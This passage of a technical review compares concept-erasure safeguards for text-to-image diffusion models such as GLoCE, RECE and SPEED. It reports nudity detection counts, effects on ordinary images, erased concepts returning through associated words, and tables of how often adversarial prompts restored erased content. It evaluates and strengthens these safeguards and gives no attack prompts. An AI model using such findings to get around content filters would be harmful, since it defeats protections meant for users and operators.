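GLoCE reduces detections by 98.9%, to 8, three of which are feet or armpits. RECE scores the same on everyday captions but has 11 times as many detections.

The gate accounts for only part of the erasure. Lee and colleagues installed 12 modules for 12 keywords related to nudity, raised the eraser's strength from 1 to 5 and chose "black modest clothes" as the replacement. They also lowered the threshold multiplier from 2.5 to 1.5, so the gates open more readily. These settings affect ordinary images more. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell by 0.39, compared with 0.01 when GLoCE erased 50 celebrities.

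SPM's 85.3% and GLoCE's 98.9% come from separate tests, and counts on I2P vary widely with the setup. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lee and colleagues count 743 body parts, Zhang and colleagues 647, and Uni-AdaVD's developers 406. Measuring how much the image gate contributes would require testing GLoCE's eraser with a prompt gate instead.

A method can also remove nearly all nudity without a gate. With a replacement chosen by SELECT, such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", SPEED left 15 of 647 detections, compared with 265 when it used the empty prompt. But the SELECT replacement also lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.3 to 28.26, about eight times the loss that GLoCE caused. This suggests that GLoCE's gate matters less for removing the target content than for preventing a strong eraser from affecting other content.

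A gate can also catch indirect requests without reading the image. *Semantic Surgery*, which estimates from the encoded prompt how strongly the target is present, reports only one remaining instance of explicit content. The paper also proposes monitoring these presence scores to detect threats. If the target still appeared in an image, an operator who had kept the scores could check whether the system had recognised the request.

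### When the surrounding words bring a concept back

An erased concept can also return when the prompt isn't meant to request it. Zhang and colleagues found that after they erased "blood", prompts with words strongly associated with blood could still produce bloodlike stains. The edit had changed how the model handled the word "blood", but other words still led to the same visual content.

They measured the strength of such associations with a language model that fills in a missing word. For each concept, they compared its probability in sentences about related things with its probability in neutral sentences:

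| Concept | Probability in related context, relative to neutral context |
|---|---|
| Knife | 63.6 times |
| Car | 5.4 times |
| Hello Kitty | 0.83 times |
| Pikachu | 0.65 times |
| Corgi | 0.16 times |
| Snoopy | 0.13 times |

They then generated images and used CLIP to count how often each erased concept came back. Concepts with higher ratios generally returned more often. The ratios for the characters are less reliable, since the test fills in only one missing word and a name like "Hello Kitty" has two. The pattern is still plausible, because many scenes suggest a knife but few suggest Snoopy unless someone names him.

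If the replacement shares many of the target's associations, the same surrounding words tend to bring back parts of the target. Words associated with "car" suggested "bicycle" far more strongly than "train", so "bicycle" is the riskier replacement, even though both are vehicles. In one set of sample images for "blood", a better replacement left the walls and floor dirty instead of bloodstained.

All of these tests used permanent edits, which act on every prompt. A gated adapter has the same weakness if its training covers only the target's name, and its gate may also stay closed when a prompt describes the target without naming it. Gates based on names therefore look better suited to characters and celebrities than to broad targets such as blood or violence. For broad targets, developers need training prompts that describe the content in many ways or a gate that takes the image as input.

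A gate on image features should react to a stain regardless of the prompt, but only if the developers built it from pictures that included stains. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor GLoCE's main paper tests this case.

### Prompts written to defeat the erasure

Lee and colleagues also tested GLoCE against two kinds of adversarial prompts, using the same nudity settings as for I2P. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the erased content came back:

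| Method | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 61.70% | 76.05% |
| UCE | 35.46% | 79.58% |
| RECE | 13.38% | 65.46% |
| MACE | 4.26% | 66.90% |
| GLoCE | 0.00% | 39.44% |

GLoCE did best in both tests, but the second still succeeded against it about two times in five. Near-perfect results on ordinary prompts evidently don't hold up against determined users. The choice of test also matters a lot, since MACE looks almost secure in the first and fails two-thirds of the time in the second.

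The main paper reports neither gate values nor an ungated run for these tests, so the 39.44% could come from gates that stayed closed or from an eraser that was too weak. Repeating the successful attempts with the gate forced open would show which. If the content disappeared, the developers would need a better gate, and if it remained, they would need to train or rebuild the eraser. With Concept Pinpoint Eraser's robustness training, developers don't have to choose, because it retrains the gate and the correction together.

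These success rates apply only to the complete system. The original weights are intact, so the protection lasts only as long as the operator keeps the adapter and gate in place.
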